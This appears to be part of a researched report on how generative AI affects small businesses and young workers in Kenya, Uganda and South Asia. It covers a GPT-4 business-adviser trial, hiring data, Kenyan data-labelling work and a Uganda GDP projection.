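The researchers recruited 640 owners of businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés. They gave a random half access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser, and gave the others written training guides. The researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, says that the trial ran from May to November 2023 and that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI before.

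On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenues or profits. Businesses in the lower half before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it than without it, while those in the upper half did about 15% better. The two results largely cancel out:

(15% − 10%) / 2 = 2.5%

The trial was too small to distinguish an average gain of 2.5% from zero. The gain for stronger businesses is less certain than the gap between the two groups, and the researchers say only that these businesses "may have benefited".

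Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

A generic suggestion, such as cutting prices, could do harm. If a shopkeeper buys 100 snacks a day for 40 shillings each and sells them for 50, her daily profit is 1,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 45, she earns only 5 shillings on each snack and has to sell 200 to make the same profit. If sales rise only to 150, her profit falls to 750 shillings even though the shop is busier.

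In other jobs, AI has helped weaker workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) compares such cases and finds that the AI either supplied expertise that weaker workers lacked or did a task it could do reliably. For instance, one company gave customer-support agents an assistant trained on its best agents' conversations, and novices improved most. The Kenyan owners, however, had to judge the AI's advice themselves, which is hardest for those who know least about running a business.

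Models released since 2023 are much better and may give fewer generic answers, especially if the assistant starts with questions about a shop's costs and customers. But a better model would not necessarily narrow the gap, because stronger owners could make better use of it too. Holtz told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests human coaches can help owners use the advice. After development, the assistant cost only a few dollars per person, so a coach would probably be the main expense.

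Two newer trials could show whether a different design works better. In Tanzania, researchers gave self-employed people a voice assistant they could call from a basic phone and question in Kiswahili, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* lists four groups, which received the assistant, recorded training, both or neither. Users had five free calls a month for six months, and the programme ended in July 2026. This design removes two obstacles many respondents complained about, the price of data and the lack of a good phone. It can also show whether training helps people use the advice.

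The other trial, in Kampala, gives entrepreneurs a customised language model focused on decisions about customers and markets, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*. Both registry entries describe plans, not results.

How long researchers follow the businesses will matter, because early effects can fade. *Short messages fall short for micro-entrepreneurs* describes an earlier programme, without AI, that sent business training by text message to small entrepreneurs in Kenya. In the study of 4,700 people, recipients' knowledge and business practices improved at first, but the benefits had disappeared after twelve months. The Kenyan AI trial followed owners for only about two and a half months, according to Columbia Business School, so its gains and losses may not have lasted either.

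### Hiring in South Asia and Africa

For respondents who want a job with an employer, the main question is whether AI has reduced hiring. The World Bank examined online job advertisements from 196,202 firms in South Asia. It estimates that the release of ChatGPT reduced advertisements for jobs with fairly high exposure to AI by 1.6% relative to jobs with fairly low exposure. The effect was larger at multinational companies and their suppliers, which can move work between countries more easily.

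The fall was much larger in a few occupations than on average. In South Asia, monthly advertisements for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20%. But another study, of 84 economies, found a strong effect in high-income countries and a small, statistically insignificant one elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because outsourcing and computer services employ a small share of workers in most poorer countries.

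But these are often the jobs that graduates want. In Kenya, computer services, finance and professional services accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. If companies in these industries stopped recruiting, total employment would change little, but graduates in Nairobi would have fewer jobs to apply for.

The customer-support assistant raised call-centre agents' output by 15%. If the number of calls stayed the same, a centre would need about 13% fewer agents (1 divided by 1.15 is 0.87). It could make the cut by not replacing people who leave, and young applicants would then bear most of the loss. But if lower costs brought in more customers, it might keep hiring.

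The South Asian figures don't separate young workers from older ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the survey's age group. In China, a study of job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found that entry-level jobs were among the hardest hit. Advertisements also miss the many jobs that people find through relatives and friends or by looking around the market, so they are a better guide to office work in Bengaluru than to most work in Uganda or Sierra Leone.

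AI also creates jobs, but so far mainly in richer countries. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs that required AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. India was among the leading middle-income countries. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers made up 40% of the jobs requiring AI skills in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. Being good at using a chatbot does not necessarily qualify a respondent for any of these jobs.

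### Data work in Kenya

Poorer countries have a larger share of the less skilled jobs that AI companies and their suppliers create. The World Bank found that a larger share of AI-related vacancies in these countries are in data entry and analysis, and a smaller share are in cloud computing or AI development.

The best-known evidence on pay dates from January 2023, when TIME reported that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label text for OpenAI. Much of the text described violence or sexual abuse, and workers told the magazine that reading it had left them mentally scarred. Sama ended the contract early, in 2022.

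The contract shows that new AI jobs can bring people income and still damage their health, so the respondents who worried about the welfare of AI workers had good reason to. But it is only one contract, and it doesn't show what Kenyan data workers earn now or what the work is like when the material is harmless.

### A projection for Uganda

In November 2026 the Ayre Think Tank estimated in its first Commonwealth Youth AI Readiness Index that AI could add US$899 million to Uganda's GDP over the next decade. Musoke (2026), in *Will Uganda's Youth Power the Ai Economy*, reports that the gain depends on Uganda creating the conditions for young people to benefit, and names gaps in infrastructure, skills and policy.

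This is a projection, so it isn't evidence that AI has already improved anyone's work. It is also modest. Uganda has 13.4 million people aged 15 to 29. If the whole gain went to them, and $899 million is the total for the decade, each would receive:

$899 million / 13.4 million = $67

That is less than $7 a year. If the $899 million is instead the yearly gain to the economy by the end of the decade, each young person's share would be $67 a year by then.

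The index ranks Uganda 23rd of 56 countries, with a score of 47.0 out of 100, below the think tank's benchmark of 53. Nigeria just passes the benchmark with 54.5, and the United Kingdom scores 70.8. Only 61 of the 102 indicators have usable data for Uganda, so the 1.7 points by which it trails Kenya mean little.

The estimate should also be read alongside official figures, cited by Musoke, showing that 51% of Ugandans aged 18 to 30 are outside employment, education and training, and that 89.2% of employment is informal. Musoke suggests that young entrepreneurs could use AI to write business plans, study their markets and improve customer service. The Kenyan owners received much the same kind of help, and the weaker half of them ended up with lower profits.
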